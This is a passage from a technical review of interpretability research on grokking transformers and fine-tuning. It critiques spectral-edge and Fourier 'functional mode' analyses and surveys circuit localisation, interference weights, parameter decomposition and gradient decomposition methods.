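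Weight decay alone doesn't explain this pattern, because five of the six non-grokking runs with weight decay didn't show it. However, an absolute difference also shrinks when all the updates become smaller, so its fall doesn't prove that training concentrated on fewer directions. Xu reports that the spectrum changes at a similar time in the principal components of the displacement and in the singular values of the weight matrices, but the three methods could still pick out different directions.

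The number of directions above the edge is less settled. The functional-modes paper treats the top three as the edge for every task. Xu's theoretical companion, which used windows of ten updates, found a single leading direction at the end of training in 9 of 12 grokking runs. One of the nine was addition with seed 42, the seed the functional-modes paper uses for its Fourier spectra. The number also depends on the definition in larger models. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, reported two leading directions for a 51-million-parameter language model. The companion paper usually finds one using the largest ratio, and two using the ratio that best tracks validation loss.

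### Three tests of the circuit and feature readings

Xu first tested whether an edge direction is concentrated in one attention head. Head purity is the largest share of a direction's squared length that falls in any one head's weights. It was about 0.14 for the top three directions in all four grokking operations, barely above the 0.125 expected if the direction were spread evenly over eight heads.

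The comparison is inconsistent because the formula takes the maximum over all combinations of layer, head and matrix type. That gives 32 blocks of 4,096 weights, each of which would hold 0.031 of the direction if it were spread evenly. If Xu followed the formula, one matrix in one head holds more than four times that share, which is a mild concentration. If Xu instead summed over the four matrix types, the direction is spread almost evenly across heads. In both cases about 86 percent of the direction lies outside the largest block, so no single head contains it, but this doesn't settle whether the direction corresponds to a circuit.

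Xu then tested whether moving along an edge direction changes activations in only a few ways. The measure was effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised squared singular values. A change spread equally over 40 perpendicular directions has an effective rank of 40. Xu found an effective rank of about 40, out of a possible 128, for every direction and operation. This counts against an edge direction corresponding to a single feature, but Xu gives no figure for random directions, so it is unclear whether 40 is high or low for these networks. A circuit with five frequencies would need at least ten activation directions.

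The third test used a sparse autoencoder with 512 entries, 32 of them active at a time. For each edge direction, Xu listed the 20 entries that changed most, then measured the overlap between two directions' lists as the number of shared entries divided by the number that appear in either list. The overlap ranged from 0.25 for addition to 0.60 for subtraction. Edge directions scored no higher than random directions in parameter space, which gave average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.83. Random lists would overlap by only about 0.02, so comparing the edge directions with random lists alone would have produced a false positive. A few autoencoder entries evidently respond to almost any change.

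This test bears only indirectly on the feature reading, under which each direction corresponds to its own feature. It measures whether several edge directions affect the same features. Xu also compared the edge directions with artificial pairs set at the same angle to each other, and obtained p-values of at least 0.97. Nearly all the artificial pairs therefore overlapped at least as much as the real ones, so the real directions may act on unusually distinct features.

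Xu concludes that the tools failed because they test for structure in heads and activations, while the edge's structure lies in the pattern of inputs it affects. The three tests make a single-head circuit or a single shared feature unlikely, but they don't exclude a distributed circuit like the one Nanda and colleagues found, whose parts are visible only in Fourier coordinates.

### From a direction to a frequency

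Xu's alternative is the test behind the functional-mode reading, a small move of the parameters along an edge direction vₖ. For addition, it has five steps:

1. Run the network on every pair (a, b) before and after the move.
2. Subtract the two residual streams at the first position after the last layer. The result, Δhₖ(a, b), is a list of 128 numbers.
3. Take its squared length, fₖ(a, b) = ‖Δhₖ(a, b)‖², which Xu calls the perturbation response.
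4. Average fₖ over all pairs with the same value of a + b modulo 97. This leaves 97 averages, one for each possible answer.
5. Use a Fourier transform to split the averages into waves that complete 1, 2, … or 48 cycles over the range of answers. The Fourier concentration F is the strongest wave's share of the total power of all the waves.

F equals 1 if the averages follow one perfect wave. If all 48 waves were equally strong, each would have a share of about 0.021, which Xu uses as the baseline.

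Squaring discards the direction of the change, so two moves that alter entirely different activations can have the same fₖ. It can also double the frequency. If Δhₖ varies in proportion to cos θ, its squared length varies with cos 2θ, so a peak at 26 in fₖ could come from a wave of frequency 13 in the activations. Xu also found a peak at 26 (F = 0.67) in the leading principal component of Δh₁, so squaring doesn't seem to have changed the frequency in that case.

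### Results for four operations

For addition, the three edge directions peaked at frequencies 26, 26 and 25, with F values of 0.33, 0.16 and 0.40. Xu calls this a collapse to a single mode, and notes that even at F = 0.40, 60 percent of the power is at other frequencies. All the spectra come from one seed and were computed after grokking.

When Xu grouped the inputs for multiplication by a·b modulo 97, the directions showed almost no structure. F was at most 0.11, and the peaks were scattered over frequencies 5, 19 and 38. Xu then grouped the inputs by discrete logarithm. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent. For example, 5² ≡ 25 and 5³ ≡ 28 modulo 97, and their product is 5⁵ ≡ 21. Multiplying numbers therefore amounts to adding their logarithms modulo 96. With inputs grouped by the sum of the logarithms, all three directions peaked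 at frequency 29, and F for the first rose from 0.054 to 0.32. The same change reduced the concentration for addition by 70 to 80 percent, so it doesn't sharpen every spectrum.

*Interpreting Grokked Transformers in Complex Modular Arithmetic*, a workshop talk, reported that networks trained on modular multiplication need components at all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this dense spectrum to the use of additive coordinates. In multiplicative coordinates, the network's embedding has only a few strong frequencies, and the neurons cluster cleanly by frequency. This supports Xu's choice of coordinates with evidence from trained networks that doesn't rely on update directions.

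Subtraction gave a weaker result. The edge directions peaked at three frequencies, 16, 6 and 32, with an average F of about 0.16. Directions in the bulk had the same average F, and Xu reports this as a negative result. The same workshop abstract mentions that subtraction "poses a strong asymmetry" for transformers. If a network treats a and b differently, averaging over all pairs with the same difference could hide part of the pattern, but Xu didn't test this.

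For a² + b², Xu tried five sets of Fourier coordinates and found no dominant frequency. Peak values of F were 0.10 to 0.15, no higher than in the bulk. One set relied on 22² ≡ −1 (mod 97), which lets a² + b² factor into (a + 22b)(a − 22b). In a two-dimensional transform over the logarithms of the two factors, 97 percent of the power lay off the diagonal. Xu interprets this as sensitivity to which pair (a, b) produced the answer. But the diagonal contains only 96 of the 9,216 cells, so evenly spread power would put 99 percent off it.

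Because a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab, Xu also tested whether the network combines addition and multiplication, using a regression to predict the full activation change from additive waves, multiplicative waves and products of the two. Adding the products raised R², the share of variation the regression accounts for, from about 0.04 to 0.16 for a² + b². But R² rose nearly as much for addition (by 0.09 to 0.11) and multiplication (by 0.10 to 0.11), which counts against Xu's claim that the products help specifically with a² + b². Some of the gain may come from the regression's extra flexibility, since a full set of products would contain about 9,200 terms for 9,409 input pairs.

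### What pure noise would give

The baseline of 0.021 is the average share of the 48 waves, but F is the share of the strongest wave, which would be well above average even if the shares were random. The following calculation is new and not from Xu's paper.

Suppose the 97 averages were pure noise, meaning independent draws from one normal distribution. The power of each wave is then the sum of two squared normal variables, one for its cosine part and one for its sine part. Such a sum follows an exponential distribution, and the 48 powers are independent. Scale them to have a mean of 1, and think of each as the running time of a timer. With 48 timers running, the first stops after 1/48 on average. Exponential waiting times have no memory, so the next takes a further 1/47, and so on down to 1 for the last. The expected value of the largest power is therefore

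H₄₈ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/48 ≈ 4.46

where H₄₈ is the 48th harmonic number. The total power averages 48. For exponential variables, the shares are independent of the total, so the expected largest share is H₄₈/48 ≈ 0.093. The chance that the largest share reaches a value x is about 48(1 − x)⁴⁷ when x is well above 0.1. One noise spectrum in 20 reaches 0.136.

Xu's own control fits this figure better than it fits 0.021. In the wrong coordinates, multiplication gave F values between 0.054 and 0.11, on either side of 0.093. Applied to the five directions that Xu lists for addition, the noise baseline gives:

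| Direction | Peak frequency | F | Relative to 0.021 | Relative to 0.093 | Chance that one noise spectrum reaches F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ (edge) | 26 | 0.33 | 16× | 3.6× | Under 1 in a million |
| v₂ (edge) | 26 | 0.16 | 7.6× | 1.7× | About 1 in 75 |
| v₃ (edge) | 25 | 0.40 | 19× | 4.3× | Under 1 in a million |
| v₄ (bulk) | 8 | 0.18 | 8.6× | 1.9× | About 1 in 230 |
| v₅ (bulk) | 26 | 0.12 | 5.7× | 1.3× | About 1 in 9 |

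The strongest results hold up, since noise almost never produces values as high as 0.33 or 0.40, or the 0.32 found for multiplication in logarithmic coordinates. But the "19-fold" elevation for addition shrinks to about fourfold. The distinction between edge and bulk is also less clear, because v₂ is less concentrated than v₄. If only v₁ belongs to the edge, as the companion paper's count for this run suggests, the most concentrated direction is in the bulk.

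The results for a² + b² are close to what noise produces. Four of Xu's five coordinate systems are one-dimensional, and three directions in each give 12 spectra. If these were independent noise spectra, the chance that at least one would reach 0.15 is about one in four.

Frequency 26 is among the three strongest in the spectra of all five directions, whereas any given frequency would be in the top three of a noise spectrum only one time in 16. So the pattern is real, but it isn't confined to the edge. A network that represents sums by a wave of frequency 26 might respond at that frequency to almost any change in its attention weights. Computing F for random directions in the trained network would test this. Xu used random directions as a control in the autoencoder test, but the paper reports no such control for the Fourier analysis.

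A simple trend can also produce a strong peak when the grouping variable has a natural order. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu ran the test on networks that track how deeply brackets are nested, with 13 depths and therefore only six frequencies. F reached 0.87 in one run and averaged about 0.68 over three seeds. Noise would give 0.41 on average, and a response that increases linearly with depth would give 0.62. The edge and the bulk both peaked at the one-cycle frequency, so the test did not distinguish them.

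### The claimed match with circuit frequencies

Xu argues that circuit analysis describes the network that training produces and the spectral edge describes how training gets there, because the same frequencies appear in both. As evidence, Xu attributes to Nanda and colleagues a network that uses frequency 25 for addition modulo 97. But Nanda and colleagues report no network for modulus 97. Their main network used modulus 113, and they also tested 53, 109 and 401.

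Even with the same modulus, matching frequencies across papers would mean little. If a + b = c, then 3a + 3b = 3c, so multiplying every number by 3 preserves addition but turns each frequency into a different one. The network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, so no frequency has an advantage before training, and the random seed determines which ones the network uses. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their main experiment with four other seeds, one network used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 and another used 40, 44 and 53.

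*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that one-layer MLPs use about p/2 frequencies for modulus p, that one-layer transformers use far fewer, and that changing the training settings produces different circuits.

To compare the two kinds of evidence fairly, researchers could find the key frequencies in the final weights of one of Xu's addition networks and check whether 26 is among them. They could then remove that frequency from the same network and see whether accuracy collapses. Xu's paper reports neither the check nor the removal. If the frequencies matched, the simplest explanation would be that the edge directions strengthen or trim the Fourier circuit. The functional-mode and circuit readings would then describe the same thing at two levels of detail.

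### Coordinates chosen in advance

The algebra determines the grouping variable for addition and multiplication, so the multiplication result counts as a successful prediction. Five reasonable choices of grouping variable failed for a² + b².

Xu originally expected the leading directions to align with one dominant frequency. After the results for subtraction and a² + b², Xu replaced this hypothesis with the broader claim that the directions define a low-dimensional functional subspace, the set of all weighted sums of the responses f₁, f₂ and so on up to the edge. This claim is hard to test because three functions can never span more than three dimensions, so random directions would satisfy it equally well. For the two harder tasks, the only evidence of functional structure is therefore weak Fourier peaks and an R² of 0.16.

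### Reuse across tasks

Xu's last experiment tested whether networks reuse functional modes. For the a² + b² task, F at frequency 26 was 0.20 in a network trained on addition, multiplication and a² + b² together, compared with 0.09 in a network trained on a² + b² alone. Xu had found the peak for addition at frequency 26, and infers that a² + b² reused the addition mode. A noise spectrum reaches 0.20 only about once in 750 times, so the additive pattern is probably real.

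It is less certain whether the a² + b² task reuses the addition computation. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) uses networks in which the tasks share every layer except a final linear map. The input consists of a and b with no indication of the task, so the residual stream for a given pair is the same vector for all three tasks. Since fₖ measures changes in that vector, it will pick up the addition computation whether or not the a² + b² output uses it. The final maps for the three tasks are also nearly perpendicular to each other, so each uses largely separate directions of the stream. To show reuse, Xu would need to measure the change in the a² + b² output alone, or remove the additive mode and check whether the network fails at a² + b².

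Two papers disagree about the order in which the three-task network learned its tasks. The functional-modes paper says that it grokked addition at step 17,900, multiplication at 24,800 and a² + b² at 30,500. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* gives the same three numbers for seed 42, but assigns them to multiplication, a² + b² and addition, respectively. It reports the same order for the other two seeds at that weight decay. If the second order is right, a² + b² generalised 5,700 steps before addition, so it could not have reused a finished addition circuit. It might still have shared one that was forming, since Nanda and colleagues found that the Fourier circuit develops well before test accuracy rises.

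### Interference weights and co-usage

Xu also asks whether edge directions might be side effects of packing many computations into one set of weights. The idea comes from Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note whose authors ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence. A network with features in superposition must also compress the connections between them. Researchers can expand the compressed weights into a table of virtual weights, with one entry for each pair of features. Some virtual weights are needed for the computation, while others, called interference weights, exist only because of the compression.

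Suppose a network represents five features in two dimensions as unit vectors pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon, and only has to copy each feature to its own output. The ideal weight table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, but the actual table has 0.31 for neighbouring corners and −0.81 for the others. These off-diagonal entries are real connections that the task doesn't need. Olah and colleagues define interference either as the difference between the actual and ideal weights or as a weight whose removal doesn't raise the loss.

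Xu's co-usage analysis tries to make a similar distinction between update directions. For each input x, Xu computes aₖ(x), the component of that input's loss gradient along vₖ, and correlates these values across inputs for each pair of directions. After grokking, separate groups of inputs activated different directions above the edge, while the directions below it responded diffusely and were strongly correlated with one another. Xu therefore regards the directions above the edge as genuine modes and those below it as interference.

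For networks with several tasks, Xu also computed a sharedness score, which measures how evenly the tasks use a direction. The score is (ΣU)² / (T·ΣU²), where U is each task's average squared activation and T is the number of tasks. It equals 1 when all tasks use the direction equally and 1/T when only one does. Directions above the edge scored 0.8 to 0.9, and those below it scored 0.3 to 0.5.

The analogy with interference weights is loose. Xu treats a direction's singular value as its virtual weight and calls the value corrected for co-usage its effective weight, whereas Olah and colleagues use "effective weights" for the virtual weights themselves. More importantly, low correlation between directions doesn't show that a direction helps the network. To test that under the loss-based definition, Xu would have to remove each direction and measure the change in loss.

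Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that a trained one-layer language model had both helpful and harmful virtual weights (connections between features) at every size. The largest virtual weight from the fragment "IN" favoured "utions" as the next fragment, which never follows "IN" in the training text. Large size was therefore a poor sign that a virtual weight was useful. It is an open question whether the same holds for update directions, which the spectral edge ranks by size.

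### What Xu does not claim

The functional-modes paper lists its own limits. Xu does not claim:

- an exact decomposition, since F is at most 0.40 in the spectra reported after grokking and R² for a² + b² is at most 0.16;
- that the results hold beyond modular arithmetic;
- a complete theory, because the two conjectures about why training selects these modes remain unproved;
- a good description of subtraction, where the edge doesn't separate from the bulk.

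The conjectures also don't predict which frequencies, or how many, a network will learn. Xu calls language models the critical test, and accepts that if functional modes don't appear in them, the work will have described only a property of tasks with a known symmetry.

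## Tests of where an update sits in the parameters

Xu's head-purity test measures how much of a direction falls in any one attention head. A direction spread across many heads may still be concentrated in some other unit of the network. Researchers have run similar tests with whole matrices, single weights, and components learned from the network itself, and the results depend heavily on the unit.

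### A few directions for the whole model, many for each matrix

In the three-task networks of *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu could restore most of the accuracy from a few trajectory components, but usually not from the largest rank-one pieces of each matrix's ΔW.

Xu's third reconstruction, a joint SVD, flattens each ΔW into a row, stacks the 12 or 24 rows into a matrix and keeps its largest singular components. Xu applied all three reconstructions only to the layers that the tasks share and left everything else at its trained value. The accuracies below cover all 15 networks.

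| What Xu kept of the change in the shared layers | Accuracy, averaged over the three tasks |
|---|---|
| The 64 largest pieces of each matrix's ΔW | 3 to 87 percent |
| Half of the pieces of the joint SVD | 1 to 11 percent |
| Three trajectory components | 57 to 99 percent |
| Five trajectory components | 93 to 99 percent |
| Everything (the trained network) | 98 to nearly 100 percent |

Xu concludes that coordinated changes across all the matrices encode the algorithm, and that only the training path reveals them. The failure of the joint SVD is weak support for this, because the joint SVD pairs the entry in row 5, column 9 of an attention matrix with the entry at the same position in an MLP matrix, and those two positions are unrelated.

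Part of the contrast between the other two methods is mathematically guaranteed. The total weight change from training is one direction in parameter space, so moving the initial weights along it by its full length reproduces any trained network exactly. But the update to a single weight matrix, ΔW, can have any rank, so it has no guaranteed one-direction description.

Xu also found that a few components of the whole training path nearly contain the displacement. A straight path would need only one component, and a path with a single sharp turn, such as one from memorising to generalising, lies in a plane and needs two. The networks needed two to six components to reach 95 percent of the trained accuracy, which suggests that their paths turned only a few times but reveals little about where the algorithm sits in the parameters. The count also depends on the threshold. At 99 percent, two of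 the 15 networks needed more than 30 components, mainly because of the a² + b² task.

The methods also discard different amounts. Three trajectory components hold over 96 percent of the path's variance, while the 64 largest pieces of each ΔW hold just under 90 percent of its squared size in the two smaller models. A network that needs precise weights might keep working after the smaller loss and fail after the larger one, regardless of the method. Adding random noise as large as the discarded part would test this, but Xu doesn't report this control.

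The per-matrix result is still a reason for caution when interpreting singular vectors. In the smallest network, accuracy at rank 64 fell from 67 percent to 3.5 percent as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 1, but the distribution of singular values barely changed. The spectrum of a ΔW therefore doesn't show how much of the network's function depends on the components with small singular values.

### Directions that belong to one task

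The same networks do contain directions that matter mainly for one task. These are the ten directions along which that task's gradients vary most. When Xu removed the ten addition directions from the final weights, accuracy on addition fell by 10 to 35 percentage points, while accuracy on the other two tasks changed by at most one point. Removing the directions for both addition and multiplication also did little harm to accuracy on a² + b².

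Every network had a selectivity index above 0.96, which means the other tasks lost less than about 2 percent as much accuracy as the target task. Within the shared layers, the index was only 0.65 to 0.88, so the other tasks lost 6 to 21 percent as much as the target task. Each task's final map probably explains some of the difference, because its weights receive a gradient only from that task, so directions that include those weights will be selective.

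Xu also reports that the tasks' gradient subspaces are nearly orthogonal, with an average overlap of 0.06 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical subspaces. Random subspaces are also nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. If the overlap is an average squared cosine, two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.08 (10/128). The measured values therefore don't prove that training kept the tasks apart, and the ablations are better evidence.

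None of these task directions is a dominant direction of training, because removing any of the three leading trajectory components breaks all the tasks. This was expected for the first component, which accounts for 90 to 97 percent of the path's variance, so removing it nearly undoes training. The result is more informative for the second and third, which account for only a few percent. In these networks, at least, the directions along which training moved furthest do not correspond to circuits, although narrower directions pass the ablation test for circuits.

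### Whether training moves the weights that matter most

*Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) studied whether fine-tuning concentrates on the individual weights that matter for the task, in language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The study used LoRA adapters, which have two thin matrices, B and A. B starts at zero, so an adapter has no effect before training. In the main experiments, Sehanobish and Lovering froze A at random values and trained only a chosen subset of the entries of B.

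To choose the subset, they ran about 50 examples through the untrained adapter and recorded the gradient for every entry of B. They then scored the entries in two ways:

- The gradient-magnitude score averages an entry's gradients over the examples and drops the sign of the result. It is high when most examples push the entry the same way.
- The Fisher score averages the squared gradients. It is high when the entry has large gradients, even if they point in opposite directions.

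An entry with gradients of 3 and −3 on two examples scores 0 on the first measure and 9 on the second. An entry with gradients of 1 and 1 scores 1 on both. Sehanobish and Lovering use "circuit" to mean the highest-scoring entries, typically 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

The choice of entries mattered a great deal in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.6 percent of 500 competition mathematics problems. Training 50,000 random entries raised this to 55.2 percent, while training 50,000 high-scoring entries raised it to 75 or 76 percent, as good as training the full adapter. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example answers, random entries did nearly as well as selected ones on most tests.

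Sehanobish and Lovering then compared how far training had moved the 10,000 highest-scoring entries (the circuit entries) and 10,000 random ones. The comparison covered two models, two sets of mathematics problems and both scores. Under reinforcement learning, the mean squared movement of circuit entries was 1.35 to 2.05 times that of random entries. Under supervised fine-tuning, it was 0.24 to 0.46 times. In root-mean-square terms, circuit entries moved 16 to 43 percent farther than random ones under reinforcement learning, and a distance about a third to a half shorter under supervised fine-tuning.

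Their explanation is that gradients add up differently over time in the two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradients at successive steps point in similar directions, so almost every entry makes steady progress. In reinforcement learning, they are nearly perpendicular from step to step in most of the base models, so most entries move back and forth and end up near where they started, and only those pushed consistently in one direction move far. This accounts for the ratios above 1, but it predicts a ratio near 1 for supervised fine-tuning, where the measured ratios are less than half that. One possible reason is that optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. High-scoring entries would then move little faster despite their large gradients, and might settle early while other entries kept moving.

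The weights to which the loss was most sensitive before supervised fine-tuning were not the ones that changed most. SVD ranks directions by the size of the change, so a weight can contribute little to an update's leading singular vectors and still have a large effect on the model's answers.

The circuits here are sets of selected entries of B, which differs from what the word usually means in interpretability research. An entry of B adds one random mixture of the layer's inputs to one output coordinate, so it has no meaning of its own. When Sehanobish and Lovering drew a new random A, different entries scored highest, but they were in the same matrices and layers. The matrices and layers are therefore a more reliable finding about location than the individual entries. In the base models, the selected entries clustered in the first few layers and were especially common in the value matrices,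 which determine what information an attention head passes on. These matrices held about 1 percent of the entries of B but 21 to 39 percent of the circuit.

An ablation gives the scores some causal support. Zeroing the high-scoring entries of a fully trained adapter lowered accuracy faster than zeroing random ones. The gap reached 12.2 points in an adapter that had improved accuracy by 21.6 points in total. The accuracies of these adapters match those from reinforcement learning, which moves high-scoring entries further. Zeroing the high-scoring entries therefore removes more of the adapter than zeroing the same number of random ones. A stricter control would have matched the two sets for the size of their entries.

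Standard circuit discovery works with larger units, namely attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares a model's circuits before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it. On most tasks, the circuit's faithfulness (how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own) stayed above 80 percent throughout, although its parts and connections changed. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that the same search method finds circuits about half as large after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning as before it. Since fine-tuning reshapes circuits, scores computed before training can miss the circuit that training builds. A fuller test would locate the circuit before and after training and measure how much of the update falls on each version.

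### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition doesn't assume that heads, matrices or single weights are the right units. It learns the units by splitting a trained network's weights into components that meet four aims:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs only a few of them for any given input.
- On that input, one can remove the rest, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
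- Each component is as simple as possible.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes a practical way to split each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. Unlike the components of an SVD, subcomponents need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix. They can therefore represent more mechanisms than the matrix has dimensions.

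A small auxiliary network estimates each subcomponent's importance for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full. The training loss penalises both changes in the main network's output and high importance, so a subcomponent can keep a low importance only if the output doesn't depend on it.

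Testing all combinations matters because the effects of components can cancel. Suppose component A adds 1 to an output and component B subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant components together would class both as unused. Removing A alone changes the output by 1, which shows that the network uses both.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, compared this method with SVD. They trained a two-layer transformer to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copy whatever followed it, a task with a known two-step solution. The method recovered both steps and matched the model's output with fewer pieces than SVD. They also applied the method to the language model GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two rank-one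 directions in the first MLP layer made the correct sport much less likely for one athlete and hardly affected the other.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report the largest test so far of a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of which are in the 24 matrices that they decomposed. Their version of the method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the combination of removals that does the most damage, because random removals rarely include the worst case. It produced 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever used. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text.

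The number of subcomponents in use barely changed when Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many, which suggests that it reflects the network and not the size of the dictionary. The method only partly achieves its aim of making unimportant subcomponents removable without changing the model's predictions. Random removals raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, about the level it had reached after 27 percent of its training. The adversarial search did far more damage. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, a measure of how much they differ, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal.

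### Why spread across heads doesn't refute a circuit

At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of earlier positions to determine where to take information from. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, each layer has one query matrix with a separate block of outputs for each of its six heads, and the key matrix has the same structure. A subcomponent could therefore lie entirely in one head or extend over all six.

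In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, no query or key subcomponent was confined to a single head, and most had appreciable weight in all six. They acknowledge that this alone is weak evidence that subcomponents act across heads, because weight in a head may have no effect there. They therefore also studied particular behaviours. One head in this layer puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous word fragment, and researchers would normally call it the "previous token head". Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each with weight in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent text in every head that had attended strongly to it. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

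A training update that strengthened only these two subcomponents would fail a head-purity test because it would be spread over several heads. A researcher who measured the largest share in any one head could conclude that the update didn't correspond to a circuit. But the two subcomponents are a circuit, because they are an identifiable part of the parameters that carries out an identifiable computation.

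Spread isn't evidence for a circuit either, since a random direction is also spread over the heads. The ablation is what distinguishes the previous-token subcomponents from a random direction. Some computations are also less spread out than others. Another query subcomponent in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" after words like "it" or "there", and its weight lies mostly in one head, with a smaller part in a second. The evidence comes from a few behaviours in one small model, but one clear case is enough to show that a circuit doesn't have to be concentrated in one head.

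### Sparse directions in per-example gradients

Gradients are closer to weight updates than finished weights are. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces L3D, a method that decomposes gradients. For each example, L3D takes the output for another random example as a reference and computes the gradient of the distance between the two outputs with respect to the parameters. It then learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space such that adding a few of them together approximately reproduces the gradient for any one example. Each direction is a candidate circuit that matters for some inputs and is inactive for the rest.

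L3D recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. In one, a network with five hidden units computed weighted sums of ten inputs, so the mechanisms for different inputs had to share weights. The method found ten directions, one for each input, and the coefficients that Chrisman and colleagues read from them correlated with the true ones (R² = 0.92). Chrisman and colleagues also tested whether moving the parameters along a direction changes only the outputs that depend on its mechanism. In a toy model that squares its inputs, this held approximately, even for fairly large moves.

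They also applied L3D to one attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories. The 100 directions left 40 percent of the gradient unexplained, by the paper's error measure, so the decomposition is rough. Many directions still had a recognisable role. One mattered most after "Once upon", and another when the next word was "you" after a character had said "Thank".

A training step adds up gradients over many examples, and in principle one could write each example's contribution as a short list of such directions. Adding up these lists would show which candidate circuits the step had changed. L3D doesn't do this yet. It uses gradients of the distance between pairs of outputs rather than of the training loss, and Chrisman and colleagues compute them at a single point, after training has finished. They propose fine-tuning a model only along chosen directions but did not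 try it.

### Fine-tuning by rescaling existing subcomponents

A small exploratory experiment did something similar with the subcomponents of the 67-million-parameter model, but the researcher fixed the update's location in advance instead of finding where an ordinary update lands. Fine-tuning could change only a multiplier on each of a few selected subcomponents, so it could strengthen, weaken or reverse existing mechanisms but not add new ones. The goal was to destroy the model's ability to predict German text while preserving its ability to predict English.

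The researcher began with the 16 subcomponents that seemed most relevant to German. Training their multipliers removed the German but often damaged French, Spanish and Italian, possibly because nearly all of the 16 respond to foreign languages in general, according to their automatically generated descriptions. Only one description mentioned German alone, and training just that subcomponent's multiplier worked better. As few as four German word fragments were enough to push German to chance level with little harm to English, while LoRA adapters needed about 32. The best setting reversed the sign of the subcomponent. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, but Italian suffered, apparently because the subcomponent also responds to some Italian text, which its description omitted.

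The researcher also trained a rank-one LoRA adapter on only the matrix that contains the German subcomponent, and it still did large damage to French, Spanish and Italian. Confining the update to the right direction within that matrix, however, made it largely specific to German.

The advantage in data is smaller than it looks, because the decomposition and the descriptions had already used a large amount of text, including German. Removing an ability is also easier than teaching one. The experiment shows that an update along a single learned component can have a narrow and partly predictable effect, but not that ordinary fine-tuning produces such updates.

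### What a direct comparison would need

Parameter decomposition splits up trained weights, and L3D splits up gradients at a trained network. Neither starts from the dominant directions of an update, so their results show that distributed circuits can exist, but not that dominant directions are such circuits. The only attempt to compare dominant directions with distributed circuits is *SVD and VPD*, a blog post by the pseudonymous bigsnarfdude (2026) on a 13-billion-parameter model. It is too limited to settle much, because the author decomposed the fine-tuned weights instead of the weight difference and stopped the run after 11,800 of 50,000 planned steps.

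Properly comparing a network before and after training would first require one set of components for both versions. A weight matrix has many possible decompositions, so separate decompositions of the two versions might differ for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the possibilities by tying each weight component to a feature in the network's activations. They asked a language model to pick the odd one out from five text examples, four of which activated the same component. For one matrix of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, it succeeded 62 percent of the time with their components and 20 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance, with those from VPD. The clear subcomponents in the 67-million-parameter model may therefore not carry over to larger models without changes to the method. Cao and colleagues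 suggest extending their approach to the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but leave that to future work.

Given shared components, one could measure how much of a dominant direction lies in their span. The following estimate is not from any of these papers. The subcomponents of Bushnaq and colleagues span at most 38,912 of the roughly 28 million dimensions of the decomposed parameters, so a random direction would have about 0.14 percent of its squared length in that span. A dominant direction with, say, 30 percent there would be far above chance.

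Even that would not be enough to support the circuit reading. Every gradient is a sum of outer products that involve the network's own activations, and the subcomponents read directions in those same activations. Any gradient might therefore overlap with the subcomponents more than a random direction does, so updates from training on scrambled labels would make a fairer baseline. Weight decay also produces overlap. Because the subcomponents add up to almost exactly the network's weights, the pull towards smaller weights lies almost entirely in their span, with nearly equal amounts of every subcomponent. A direction that loads heavily on a few subcomponents and hardly at all on the others would be evidence for a circuit. Ablating those few should then remove the ability that the training added and leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

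## Reading the main directions of fine-tuned models as features

If the leading singular directions of a fine-tuned model's ΔW are features, they should represent what the model learned in fine-tuning. To test this, researchers have looked for inputs whose activations align with the directions, matched the directions to words, and kept only the leading directions to see what the model can still do.

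### Monitoring activations along the top directions

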